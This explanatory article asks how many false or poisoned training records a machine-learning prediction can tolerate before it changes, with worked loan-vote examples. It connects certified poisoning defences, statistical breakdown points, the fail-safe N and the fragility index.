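# How many false observations can a machine-learning prediction tolerate?

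## What does it mean for a prediction to tolerate false observations?

A machine-learning model bases its predictions on past observations, some of which may be false. A clerk may mistype an outcome, a labelling contractor may click the wrong box, or someone may plant false records on purpose, which computer scientists call data poisoning. The tolerance of a prediction is the number of false records that can be added to the data before the prediction changes. An older, related idea in statistics is the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad observations that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. Learning theorists and security researchers later studied the question for trained models, each naming the quantity differently and counting it in slightly different ways.

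Suppose a lender assesses each new applicant by looking up earlier borrowers with a matching income, occupation and loan size. For one applicant, the lender finds ten matches, of whom six repaid and four defaulted. A model that follows the majority predicts "repaid" by a margin of two votes. If the lender's data then gains a false record of a matching borrower who defaulted, the vote becomes six to five and the prediction doesn't change. A second false default ties the vote at six each, so there is no majority to follow.

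A tie counts as a change here, so the tolerance of this prediction is one. If the lender settled ties in favour of "repaid", the prediction would tolerate two false defaults and change only at the third. Published methods also have to set a rule for ties. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) numbers the possible answers in advance and chooses the lower-numbered answer in a tie.

For the general case, write f(D, x) for the answer that a learner f gives at input x after training on dataset D. The tolerance of that answer is

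t(f, D, x) = the largest m such that f(D ∪ A, x) = f(D, x) for every set A of at most m added observations.

Because the definition covers every possible set of false records, the most damaging set determines the tolerance. A thousand false defaults by borrowers who look nothing like the applicant would leave the ten-record vote unchanged, but its tolerance is still one because some pair of false records would change the answer. Identical records count separately. If training involves random choices, the random seed must stay fixed, or the answer could change without any false records. If no number of added records can change the answer, the tolerance is infinite, though that doesn't necessarily make the model good.

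Papers differ on where the count stops. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, define a "certified radius" almost as above, as the largest number of changes that leaves the prediction the same. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, count the smallest number of changes that produces the opposite answer, and note that the other convention gives one less. So a published "robustness" of two may mean a tolerance of two or of one. This hardly matters with thousands of votes, but for the applicant with ten matching records, a tolerance of one means that a second false default can change the prediction.

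### Four ways to change a dataset

Adding records is only one way to corrupt a dataset. A threat model specifies which changes are possible and how many can occur. Most threat models combine four basic operations, and the ten records illustrate the most damage a single use of each can do.

| Change | Worst single case | Vote afterwards | Lead in votes | Changes the answer survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
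| Add | a false default joins | 6 to 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove | a true repayment disappears | 5 to 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Relabel | a repayment becomes a default | 5 to 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace | a false default takes the place of a repayment | 5 to 5 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a default reduces the lead by one, because defaults gain a vote while the six repayments stay the same. Relabelling a repayment as a default reduces the lead by two, since repayments also lose a vote. A prediction can therefore survive one addition but fail after one relabelling, so a tolerance figure means little unless the kind of change is specified.

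Replacement and relabelling have the same effect in the table only because the ten records are identical except for their outcomes. In general, replacement is stronger because it can also change a record's features. For example, it can turn an unrelated borrower's record into a default by a person just like the applicant.

Researchers also count the same change differently. Levine and Feizi measure an attack by the number of records that appear in only one of the two versions of the dataset. A relabelled record therefore counts as two changes, the removal of the original and the insertion of the altered copy, so a guarantee against nine changes covers only four altered records. Chen and colleagues count a modified record as one change. So do Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, who define a separate adversary for each of the four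 operations and another that may both add and remove records.

Removal can also be used to check a dataset that may already contain false records. Addition assumes the current dataset is sound and considers what could be added to it. An auditor may instead have a file that already contains up to n planted records, with no way to tell which they are. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, which presents a verification tool called Antidote, handles this case by considering every version of the dataset with up to n records deleted. One of those versions is the file as it stood before the planting. If all the versions give the same prediction, the planted records made no difference, whichever ones they were. The loan prediction passes this check for one suspect record (five to four at worst) and fails it for two.

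### Chance, choice and the average

Tolerance is measured against the worst possible false records, and ordinary mistakes are less harmful. An adversary who adds two matching records can mark both "defaulted" and produce a tie every time. If a coin toss sets the two outcomes instead, both are marked "defaulted" only one time in four, and the prediction stands the other three times.

In large datasets, random and adversarial corruption have very different effects. Blanc, Huang and colleagues recount in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) that many efficient learning algorithms can be adapted to reach high accuracy when each label flips at random, at any rate safely below one half. When an adversary chooses the corruption, the share of corrupted examples essentially determines the lowest error any algorithm can achieve. More data averages out random flips, but an adversary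 who controls a fixed share of the dataset also gets more records to corrupt.

An adversary also does more damage when it can choose which examples to corrupt. In malicious noise, chance selects the examples and the adversary rewrites them. In nasty noise, the adversary reads the whole dataset before selecting. Blanc and colleagues compared the two for learners that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that adding one positive and one negative copy of the same case doesn't change the output. The majority vote over the ten records is such a learner, because an extra repayment and an extra default cancel. If an efficient learner of this type withstands malicious noise at some rate, Blanc and colleagues can convert it into an efficient learner that withstands nasty noise at any rate below half of that. They also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no general conversion does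 better than half. The factor of two resembles the effect of relabelling, since an adversary who can overwrite a chosen record removes a true vote and adds a false one.

The tolerance is therefore pessimistic for a lender worried only about typing errors, but it is the right figure for someone who suspects the errors are deliberate or does not know how they arose.

Tolerance is also a property of a single prediction. A lender that decides ten thousand applications loses a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy when one decision flips from right to wrong, and would probably never notice. Much of the older theory concerns average accuracy. Levine and Feizi point out that guarantees of average accuracy are derived by assuming that the test cases and the clean training data come from the same distribution, and that they don't guarantee the result for any specific case. An adversary who targets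 one case can do more damage there than the average suggests. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) allows for an adversary who knows the test case in advance, uses the entire budget on it, and switches to different corruptions for the next case.

Good average accuracy may not even be a sign that a model tolerates false observations. Gao and his co-authors attacked nearest-neighbour models, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network on real datasets, and found that methods with high ordinary accuracy could be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. They tentatively suggest that complex models fit the training data more closely, so a few altered records near the target have more effect. The finding covers only a handful of methods and may not hold generally, but it is enough to show that tolerance can't be inferred from an accuracy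 score.

### Unchanged answers and correct ones

A prediction can tolerate false observations and still be wrong. If the applicant takes the loan and defaults, the prediction "repaid" was wrong from the start, even though its tolerance was one. Balcan and colleagues give the extreme case of a learner that answers "negative" to everything, whatever the data. No amount of poisoning can change its answers, so it has a guarantee of stability against an unlimited budget, even though it is wrong on every positive case.

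Gao and colleagues set the robustness of an already wrong prediction at zero, since an adversary needs no changes to make it wrong. But their certificates have to hold whether or not the prediction is right, because a learner usually cannot know. Like the certificates, tolerance as defined above concerns only whether the prediction changes.

A prediction can be guaranteed correct, but only under assumptions about the world. The learner that Balcan and colleagues propose returns an answer together with a level η. The answer is certain to be correct if the true rule belongs to a class of rules fixed in advance and the adversary has corrupted at most a share η of the training records. The true rule makes no errors on the clean data, so its error rate on the corrupted data is at most η. It must therefore be among the rules in the class with error no higher than η. If all of those rules give the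 same answer for the applicant, that answer is correct. If they disagree, the learner cannot guarantee any answer at that level and has to lower η or abstain.

The guarantee's usefulness depends on how tightly the class restricts the possible rules. Blum and Saless (2024) observe in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* that the guarantee becomes vacuous for highly flexible classes. The learner must abstain whenever two rules in the class fit the training data perfectly but differ on the new case, even if nobody has corrupted the data. A sufficiently flexible class contains such a pair for almost any new case. Blum and Saless modify the definition so that nontrivial guarantees are still possible. The original difficulty seems hard to avoid entirely, though, because data alone can show that an answer is stable, but concluding that it is correct always requires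 an assumption about what kind of rule generated the data.

### Proof from below, search from above

Subtraction gives the tolerance for ten votes, but for a trained model the definition requires retraining on every dataset that the threat model allows. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* gives a toy example with 13 records, where checking every version with up to two records removed takes 92 decision trees. With 1,000 records and up to ten removed, there are about 10²³ versions. Gupta and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers under relabelling, deciding whether the count lies below a given threshold is NP-complete. Nobody knows an efficient exact method for NP-complete problems, and few computer scientists expect one.

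Researchers therefore bound the tolerance from below and above. A certificate is a proof that no allowed set of changes up to some size alters the prediction, so it gives a lower bound. Antidote produces certificates with a method that is sound but incomplete. Every prediction it certifies is robust, but it fails to certify some robust predictions, so a missing certificate is not evidence of fragility.

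A search may also give an upper bound on the tolerance by finding a specific set of changes that flips the prediction. If retraining with three particular false records reverses the prediction, the tolerance is at most two. A failed search does not establish a bound, since a better search might have succeeded.

The two bounds can be far apart. Gupta and colleagues computed both on a public loan dataset with 11,200 training records. The lower bound averaged about 111 relabelled records across the test cases, and the upper bound about 3,548. This range reflects uncertainty about the true count, in addition to any real variation between applicants. Gupta and colleagues define the count over all linear classifiers that reproduce every altered label exactly, but a particular training procedure may misclassify some training records, so its prediction could change after fewer relabellings than the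 lower bound suggests.

Certified accuracy combines certificates for single predictions into a measure of the whole model. At m changes, it is the share of test inputs that the model predicts correctly and with a certificate against m or more changes. It equals ordinary accuracy at m = 0 and never rises as m grows. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, one version of Levine and Feizi's method classified about 70 per cent of test images correctly, and its certified accuracy fell to 50 per cent at nine insertions or deletions among 50,000 training images.

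Certified accuracy counts a prediction only if it is correct as well as stable. A learner that always answers "negative" is perfectly stable, but its certified accuracy at every m is only the share of test cases that really are negative. The measure is also conservative, because Levine and Feizi let the adversary choose a different attack of size up to m for each test input, while a real attacker must choose one corrupted dataset for all of them. Accuracy after any single attack of size m therefore cannot fall below the certified figure and may be well above it.

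### Who needs the number

Tolerance to false observations matters to anyone who trains on data from people with a stake in the outcome. Gupta and colleagues describe a loan applicant who corrupts the training labels so that the model approves his application. Balcan and colleagues point to recommendation engines and filters for spam or fake reviews, which learn partly from what users submit. A company might profit by manipulating these systems to promote its own product or suppress a competitor's.

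The number of false observations a prediction can tolerate matters even when nobody has tampered with the data. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) studies the range of predictions that plausible corrected versions of a dataset would have produced. Meyer and colleagues trained linear models on United States mortgage records to predict whether a lender approved each loan. For 38.7 per cent of the test cases, changing a particular 1 per cent of the training labels could reverse the prediction. Those labels differ from case to case, so no single set of errors would reverse all of these predictions at once. Meyer and colleagues suggest that a lender might withhold the automatic decision for such applicants or pass their cases to a human.

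People affected by a decision can use the records themselves as well as the count. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, imagine a teacher who thinks an automated grading system has marked a student's essay unfairly. If removing a few training essays would have raised the grade, the teacher can inspect those essays and argue that they are mislabelled or irrelevant. In one of their experiments, a model misclassified a favourable film review as negative. Removing a single training example, a hostile review of another film that also mentioned sex and drugs, would have reversed the prediction.

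The model's confidence would not have been a substitute for finding a set of observations that flips the prediction. Yang and colleagues found that the smallest set they could identify tends to be larger when the predicted probability is higher, but a small set was still enough to flip many confident predictions. A prediction can also have more than one such set, and the teacher then needs to discredit only one of them.

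## How did statisticians first count the bad observations a result can bear?

In 1967 the statistician J. L. Hodges proposed a count of the bad observations that an estimate of location can bear. An estimate of location is a single number, such as the mean or the median, that describes where a set of values lies. Hodges called his count the tolerance of extreme values. According to Genton's *Breakdown-point for Spatially and Temporally Correlated Observations*, Hodges replaced some of the observations with extremely high or low values and studied how the estimate behaved.

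Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his doctoral thesis a year later, for a slightly different purpose. His thesis also developed the influence function, which estimates how far a statistic moves when one observation gets a little more weight. This estimate is a straight-line approximation, so it is only good near its starting point, and Hampel wanted to know how near. The simplest measure he could think of was the distance to the nearest pole, the amount of contamination at which the statistic becomes infinite. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of “Breakdown and Groups” by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, acknowledges that Hodges inspired him, but calls Hodges's concept much more limited and not even formally a special case of his own. As a rule of thumb, he says the straight-line estimate is very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half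 of it.

Hampel defined the breakdown point for probability distributions and never felt the need for a general version for finite datasets. David Donoho and Peter Huber supplied one in 1983, making the breakdown point a count of records.

### Adding values and replacing them

The finite-sample breakdown point is the smallest fraction of false values that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. The addition version puts k false values alongside n true ones, so the fraction is k/(n + k). The replacement version swaps k of the n true values for false ones, so the fraction is k/n.

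Suppose a lender has the incomes of ten borrowers, in thousands: 21, 24, 26, 27, 29, 31, 33, 36, 40 and 43. The mean is 31 and the median, halfway between the two middle values, is 30.

| Version | Mean of ten values | Median of ten values |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1 added value, 1/11 | 10 added values, 10/20 |
| Replacement | 1 replaced value, 1/10 | 5 replaced values, 5/10 |

One false value can move the mean to any value. If n true values have mean x̄ and a false value y joins them, the new mean is (n·x̄ + y)/(n + 1), which equals any chosen target T when y = (n + 1)T − n·x̄. A single added income of 1,131 moves the lender's mean from 31 to 131. Replacing a true value x with y can also move the mean to any value, since it shifts the mean by (y − x)/n.

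The median is much harder to move. As long as fewer than n false values are added to the n true ones, the true values form a majority, and the median stays between the smallest and largest of them. If nine enormous incomes are added to the lender's ten, the median is the tenth of 19 sorted values, which is 43, the largest true income. If ten false incomes are added, each equal to a large number M, the two middle values are 43 and M, so the median is (43 + M)/2, which grows without limit as M does.

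Replacement takes only about half as many false values as addition, because each one also removes a true value. *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points* (Serfling, 2009) builds its analysis on the observation that replacing k of N values is the same as adding k values to the N − k that remain. Replacing five of the ten incomes leaves five true ones and five false ones. For a median of N values, the addition count is N and the replacement count is (N + 1)/2, rounded down.

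Zuo (2001), in *Some quantitative relationships between two types of finite sample breakdown point*, was the first to formally derive either version from the other. His result covers estimators whose breakdown points depend only on the number of observations, and whose addition count is a rounded linear function of that number. Serfling dropped both conditions and showed that if both breakdown points approach limits as the dataset grows, those limits are equal. One of his examples is the Hodges–Lehmann estimator, the median of the averages of all pairs of values. If a share ε of the values is false, about (1 − ε)² of the pairs contain no false values. The estimate holds while at least half of the pairs are free of false values, so the limit is 1 − √½, or about 29 per cent.

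Serfling concludes that the two versions are interchangeable in practice, and jokingly pardons authors who compare one estimator's addition breakdown point with another's replacement breakdown point. The versions are interchangeable as fractions but not as counts. The median's breakdown point is one half in both rows of the table, but that means ten false records in one row and five in the other.

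Where to stop counting also varies, as it does for predictions. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, uses the largest number of changes that leaves the estimate bounded, so her breakdown point is 0 for the mean and 4/10 for the median of ten values.

### Why breakdown is the wrong event for a classifier

An estimate breaks down when bad observations can push it to infinity. A classifier's output can't go to infinity because it is always one of a fixed list of answers, and its prediction can change even when no number inside the model is extreme.

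Suppose the lender labels an applicant "high income" if he earns more than the median of the ten borrowers, which is 30. An applicant who earns 30.5 gets the label, but adding one income above 31 raises the median to 31 and he loses it, so his label's tolerance is zero. For an applicant who earns 42, adding eight enormous incomes raises the median only to 41.5, and a ninth changes the label, so the tolerance is eight. The median's breakdown point is the same in both cases because it is a property of the estimate and doesn't depend on the applicant's income.

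An example in *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) shows how much false data can influence a model without causing breakdown. The example uses logistic regression, a common classifier that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, with a penalty on large weighted sums. With k features and n records, in data without special alignments, the breakdown point is 1 − k/n. For two features and 100 records, 98 records have to be false before the coefficients can grow without limit. Someone who controlled 90 of the 100 records could therefore determine most of what the model learns without causing breakdown under this definition.

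Statisticians have tried to define breakdown for classification directly. In a reply printed with *Breakdown and Groups*, Xuming He suggests that a classification tree has broken down when it does no better than a random guess. This is sensible for the tree as a whole, but many individual predictions will have changed by then. Hennig (2004), in *Breakdown Points for Maximum Likelihood Estimators of Location-Scale Mixtures*, studies cluster analysis, which sorts unlabelled records into groups. When the standard method uses a fixed number of groups, a single extreme record can move the centre of one group arbitrarily far. Hennig defines a separate breakdown point for how the records are classified, and his numerical examples show that it is not equivalent to the breakdown point for the estimates.

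### Does a high breakdown point mean anything?

Davies and Gather have a more basic complaint, that a high breakdown point is too easy to get. An estimate that is always zero never breaks down. A less trivial example computes an ordinary least-squares slope and cuts it off at n and −n, where n is the number of observations. This estimate can never leave that range, so its breakdown point is 1. It also converges to the right answer as clean data accumulate, because the cut-off eventually lies far beyond any plausible slope.

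Equivariance rules out such tricks. An estimate of location is equivariant if adding 100 to every observation adds 100 to the estimate. No such estimate can have a breakdown point above one half, at least with an even number of observations. Hannu Oja's reply gives a short argument for this, using two altered copies of the dataset. One has the first half of the values moved up by c, and the other has the second half moved down by c. The first copy is the second shifted up by c, so their estimates differ by exactly c. Each copy keeps half of the original values, but as c grows without limit, the two estimates can't both stay near the original one.

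Davies and Gather prove a general form of this bound. They report that they know of no case without equivariance where the highest breakdown point of reasonable estimates has been proved to be below 1. They think even the equivariant case is fragile, because the argument needs the false values to be an exact shifted copy of the true ones. If the true values are 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, and one of the three false values is 0.01 away from where an exact copy would put it, it is easy to define an equivariant estimate that does not break down.

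The bound also varies with the data. In *The Breakdown Point*, Davies and Gather (2007) take eleven values, five of them equal to 1.3, and measure their spread by the median distance from the median. Changing one more value to 1.3 makes the spread zero, which counts as a breakdown for a measure of spread. If all eleven values were different, it would take five changes to make the spread zero.

The published replies mostly accept the mathematics and dispute what follows from it. Hampel points out that his definition doesn't mention equivariance, which he finds convenient where it exists but not essential. He had correlation in mind from the start, and in his view it has no equivariance. He adds that in practice gross errors often affect a single coordinate of an observation, so the errors lack the symmetry even if the ideal model has it. He advises readers to follow the spirit of the definition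 over the letter, and thinks the cut-off trick violates that spirit. Marc Genton and André Lucas propose instead that an estimate has broken down when it no longer carries information about the uncontaminated data. They have a good case in time series, where one huge outlier can drive the estimated dependence between successive values to zero. The usual definition misses this failure because zero is in the middle of the permitted range.

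Davies and Gather answered that adding a tiny sine term to a useless estimate would let it pass the new test, because its value would still vary with the clean data. They answered Hampel with an experiment. They took 20 points with a rank correlation (a measure of whether two quantities rise together) of −0.332 and moved the points one at a time. The correlation was 0.278 after three moves, 0.878 after nine, and 1 after fourteen. Every value was reasonable for the data it described, and there was no sudden collapse. By contrast, when someone moves 20 values far to the right one by one, their median stays near its old value for nine moves and jumps at the tenth.

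Davies and Gather seem right that "breakdown" is a poor word for the gradual case. But someone who only wanted to know whether the correlation was positive or negative would have had the wrong answer after three moves. Davies and Gather's other point applies almost unchanged to classifiers. An estimate that is always zero corresponds to a learner that always predicts "negative". Requiring equivariance rules out that estimate, much as certified accuracy gives that learner a lower score.

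### Counting until the conclusion changes

Two measures from applied statistics come closer to the tolerance of a prediction, because each counts up to the point where a yes-or-no conclusion changes. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed one of them, the fail-safe N, in 1979. It applies to meta-analysis, which pools several studies of one question, and addresses the worry that studies that found no effect stay unpublished. The fail-safe N is the number of such studies that would bring a significant pooled result down to the threshold of significance.

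Rosenthal's calculation uses each study's Z-score, its distance from "no effect" in standard errors. The pooled score of k studies is the sum of their Z-scores divided by √k, and it is significant in a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level if it exceeds 1.645. A null study adds nothing to the sum but raises k. If ten studies each have a Z-score of 1.5, their pooled score is 15/√10, or 4.74. Adding 73 null studies lowers it to 15/√83, or 1.646, which is just above the threshold, and adding a 74th lowers it below the threshold.

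The main objection is to the assumption that the missing studies average zero. If there is no real effect, all the studies together should average about zero, so if the published ones average above zero, the unpublished ones must average below it. In the example, 14 missing studies with an average Z-score of −0.5 are enough to overturn the result. If the added study can have any value, a single one with a Z-score of −10 is enough. The pooled score is a sum, so one extreme value can change it by any amount, just as it can change the mean. Its tolerance for arbitrary false studies is therefore zero, and the figure of 73 holds only if the missing studies average zero.

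The fragility index, which Walsh and colleagues proposed for clinical trials in 2014, counts changed outcomes instead of added studies. It applies to trials that found a significant difference between two groups in a yes-or-no outcome. The analyst takes the group with fewer events, changes one patient's outcome from "no event" to "event", recalculates the p-value with Fisher's exact test, and repeats until the p-value reaches 0.05. The index is the number of patients whose outcomes were changed.

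Imagine a trial in which 2 of 20 treated patients die and 12 of 20 untreated patients do.

| Deaths among the treated | Deaths among the untreated | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.054 |

The fragility index, which counts relabelled outcomes, is three. No other choice of two patients brings the p-value to 0.05, so the trial's conclusion has a tolerance of two relabelled outcomes. An analyst can test a regression in much the same way, by dropping records until its conclusion reverses.

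Critics object that the index largely restates the p-value and the size of the trial. Investigators usually recruit about as many patients as they need to detect the effect they expect, so a modest index is partly a result of making the trial no larger than necessary. The index also depends on the 0.05 threshold, which is arbitrary. In the last row of the table, 25 per cent of the treated patients have died against 60 per cent of the untreated, which is hardly evidence that the treatment is useless. The index does not account for how likely the changes are, though a death is harder to misrecord than a patient's report of pain. It is more informative when some outcomes are unknown. If five treated patients in this trial had dropped out and the investigators had counted them all as survivors, three deaths among those five would be enough to make the result non-significant.

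## How does a margin become a number of false observations?

The fragility index needs a new significance test after every changed outcome. In a plain vote, each false observation shifts the count by a known amount, so the tolerance follows by subtraction. Suppose a observations vote for the predicted answer and b for the runner-up, and a tie counts as a change. An adversary who can only add observations does the most damage by giving them all to the runner-up. After m additions the vote is a to b + m, so the prediction stands while a > b + m, and its tolerance is

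a − b − 1.

If an adversary relabels m of the winner's observations as the rival's, the vote becomes a − m against b + m. The prediction stands while 2m < a − b, so it survives up to (a − b − 1)/2 relabellings, rounded down. For the applicant with six repayments and four defaults, the prediction survives one addition but no relabellings. The formulas also work with more than two possible answers if b is the count for the strongest rival, because a weaker rival needs more false votes to catch up.

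The same reasoning applies to any model that compares scores. If the predicted answer leads by a margin S, and one allowed change can reduce that lead by at most c, then the lead after m changes is at least S − mc. The prediction therefore stays the same whenever m < S/c. In a plain vote, c is 1 for an added observation and 2 for a relabelled one. Weighted votes and votes of separately trained models follow the same rule with other values of c.

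The division is exact only if the adversary can repeat the largest pull every time. Otherwise it gives a certificate, which may be well below the tolerance. For example, a vote of 600 to 400 has a margin of ln(600/400) = 0.405 in log-odds. The first false vote reduces this by ln(401/400), about 0.0025, so the division certifies 162 additions. The true tolerance is higher, at 199, because each further false vote has a slightly smaller effect than the one before. Measuring the margin in votes avoids this gap because every false vote then reduces it by the same amount.

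Votes can also be graded by similarity. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *An Average Classification Algorithm*, study a classifier that gives a new case x the score

f(x) = (1/n) · Σ yᵢK(xᵢ, x),

where yᵢ is +1 or −1, the label of past case i, and K measures similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. The sign of the score is the prediction. With 1,000 past cases and a score of 0.12, the sum is 120. One added case changes the sum by at most one, so the prediction tolerates at least 119 false cases. If every case has a similarity of exactly one to itself, 119 is the exact figure, because 120 mislabelled copies of x would bring the sum to zero.

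Van Rooyen and colleagues prove a related guarantee for the classifier as a whole. If Γ is the smallest lead among the cases the classifier gets right, false data making up less than Γ/2 of the total cannot raise its error rate, whatever they contain. When Γ = 0.12, the limit is 6 per cent, or 63 false cases added to 1,000 true ones. This is just over half the direct count because the proof also covers true data that pull with full force in one direction and false data that pull with full force in the other. In the example, the true data pull with a force of only 0.12.

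### Nearest neighbours

In the loan example, every matching borrower voted. In a k-nearest-neighbour model, only the k most similar records vote, so a false record that enters this group also displaces a true one.

Suppose an adversary plants m false records right beside the applicant, all labelled with the runner-up's answer. They take m of the k places, and the k − m nearest true neighbours fill the rest. The prediction holds as long as the winner's votes among those k − m neighbours exceed the runner-up's votes among them plus m. Planting more records never helps the winner, because each one adds a vote for the runner-up and removes at most one.

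The tolerance therefore depends on the order of the neighbours as well as on the vote. In both cases below, ten neighbours split seven to three for "repaid". The three defaulters are the nearest neighbours in the first case and the furthest in the second.

| False defaults planted | True neighbours left | Vote if defaulters are nearest | Vote if defaulters are furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 to 3 | 7 to 3 |
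| 1 | 9 | 6 to 4 | 7 to 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 to 5 | 7 to 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 to 6 | 7 to 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 to 7 | 6 to 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 to 8 | 5 to 5 |

The tolerance is one when the defaulters are nearest, because each planted false default displaces a repayment, which does as much damage as relabelling one. When the defaulters are furthest away, the tolerance is four, because the first three false defaults only replace true defaults. The plain-vote formula would give three in both cases.

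Four is also the most that any ten-neighbour vote can tolerate. Once half of the k neighbours are false records, the true ones cannot outvote them even if they all agree, so the tolerance never exceeds (k − 1)/2, rounded down. This limit does not depend on the size of the dataset. A lender who expands from a thousand records to a million but keeps k at ten will find closer matches for each applicant, but five false records can still overturn any prediction.

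A larger k raises the limit but brings in borrowers who are less similar. If k is the square root of the number of records, 10,000 records give k = 100 and a limit of 49, while a million records give k = 1,000 and a limit of 499. The limit grows about tenfold, but as a share of the dataset it falls from about 0.5 per cent to 0.05 per cent.

Another option is to let every record within a fixed distance vote. No record gets pushed out, so the tolerance is again a − b − 1, and it grows with the data. Ten times as many records would turn a typical six-to-four vote into about 60 to 40, with a tolerance of 19. But an unusual applicant may have no neighbours within that distance.

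Jinyuan Jia, Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Gong proposed both kinds of vote as certified defences in 2020. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) compares the published certificates on CIFAR-10 with those of Levine and Feizi's method, in which models trained on separate parts of the dataset vote. If users accept low accuracy on clean data, the nearest-neighbour votes tolerate many more false records.

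Wang and colleagues doubt that the voting rule explains the advantage. Jia and his co-authors compared images by a standard summary of the directions of their edges, which built useful information into their models before any training. When Wang and colleagues gave Levine and Feizi's method a fixed-radius learner that used the same summary, its certificates became about as strong as Jia's. The count also depends on the summary being fixed, because the neighbour argument assumes that planting a record doesn't change any other distance. If the model learned its measure of similarity from the same data, a false record could also change which true records count as neighbours.

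### Confidence and tolerance

The model's probability here is the winner's share of the vote. A user who sees only this probability cannot work out how many false observations the prediction can tolerate.

| Vote | Probability | Additions survived | Relabellings survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 to 4 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| 600 to 400 | 0.60 | 199 | 99 |
| 5,100 to 4,900 | 0.51 | 199 | 99 |

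Votes of 6 to 4 and 600 to 400 give the same probability, but the first prediction tolerates one false observation and the second tolerates 199. A more confident prediction can even tolerate fewer, since a unanimous vote of three can be far easier to overturn than a near-even split of ten thousand. With two possible answers, n votes and a winning share of p, the lead is (2p − 1)n votes, so at a fixed level of confidence the tolerance grows almost in proportion to the number of votes.

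Confidence does determine the tolerable share of false observations. In both of the 0.60 cases, a tie requires false votes to make up one sixth of the enlarged total (2 of 12 or 200 of 1,200). Whether the share or the count matters more depends on where the false observations come from. If clerks mistype a steady percentage of records, the number of errors grows with the file, so the share is the better guide. If someone has to open a false account for each record, the effort depends on the count.

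### Contaminating a fitted distribution

Many classifiers fit a probability distribution to the data and choose the most probable answer, rather than taking a vote. Researchers at Ghent University have developed a margin for such models under the name robustness quantification. In the seminar talk *Robustness Quantification*, De Bock (2025) traces the idea to a 2014 paper he wrote with Cassio de Campos and Alessandro Antonucci. They looked for the largest change to a model's parameters that would leave its most probable answer the same.

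In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) apply this to classifiers that model features and answers jointly. Let p(c, x) be the fitted probability that a record has features x and answer c. They mix p with an arbitrary distribution q to get (1 − ε)p + εq. The robustness of a prediction is the smallest ε at which some choice of q produces a tie or a different answer.

The worst q is easy to find, because it puts all of its probability on a record with the features x and the runner-up's answer. Write p₁ and p₂ for the joint probabilities of the predicted answer and the runner-up, and d for the gap p₁ − p₂. The runner-up catches up when

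(1 − ε)p₂ + ε = (1 − ε)p₁.

Moving p₂ to the right gives ε = (1 − ε)d, and therefore

ε = d/(1 + d).

Since d can't exceed one, the limit can't exceed one half, which is also the breakdown point of the median.

The vote rule is a special case. If the lender has N records, the model stores the raw frequency of every combination of features and outcome, and a matching borrowers repaid while b defaulted, then the gap is d = (a − b)/N and the limit is (a − b)/(N + a − b). This limit equals the contamination fraction after a − b false records are added to N true ones. Adding a − b false defaults produces a tie, so the tolerance is a − b − 1. In a file of 1,000 records with ten matching borrowers, of whom six repaid and four defaulted, the gap is 0.002 and the limit is 2/1,002, so again the second false default forces a tie.

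Relabelling moves existing probability from the winner to the runner-up instead of mixing in new probability. The gap closes once probability equal to half of it has moved, so the limit is d/2, or (a − b)/2 records out of N. Statisticians call the amount of probability moved the total variation distance.

The joint gap is the margin that most classifiers report, p(predicted answer given x) minus p(runner-up given x), multiplied by the probability of seeing the features x. A confident prediction about a rare kind of applicant therefore has a small joint gap. Such a prediction should tolerate few false observations, since few true records support it.

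### From contaminated models to contaminated data

In the vote, contaminating the distribution had the same effect as adding false records to the data. For most models the effects differ, because the model is refitted after each addition. Detavernier and De Bock disturb the fitted distribution directly and leave disturbances of the training data for future work.

Naive Bayes, the simple classifier in most of their tests, shows how large the difference can be. It treats the features as independent within each class and multiplies their frequencies. Take 100 borrowers who repaid and 100 who defaulted, with ten features each. Suppose each of the applicant's ten values occurs in 95 of the repaid records and 94 of the defaulted ones. The joint probabilities are

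- 0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.299 for repayment,
- 0.5 × 0.94¹⁰ = 0.269 for default.

The gap is 0.030, so the contamination limit is 2.9 per cent, and six false records among 206 would stay below it. But two false records are enough to change the prediction. Both describe borrowers who repaid, which is the outcome originally predicted, and share none of the applicant's feature values. They lower each of the ten frequencies from 95/100 to 95/102, and multiplying the frequencies compounds the reduction. The joint probability of repayment falls to 0.248, below the 0.267 for default, so the prediction actually tolerates only one false record.

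Detavernier and De Bock also define a local measure, which contaminates each of the model's tables separately: the table of class frequencies and the table for every feature within every class. For naive Bayes, it is the value of ε that solves

p₁ = (p(c) + t) · Π(p(xᵢ|c) + t), with t = ε/(1 − ε),

where c is whichever rival reaches p₁ first. A computer can find the solution by repeated halving. For the loan example it is 0.83 per cent, much less than the global 2.9.

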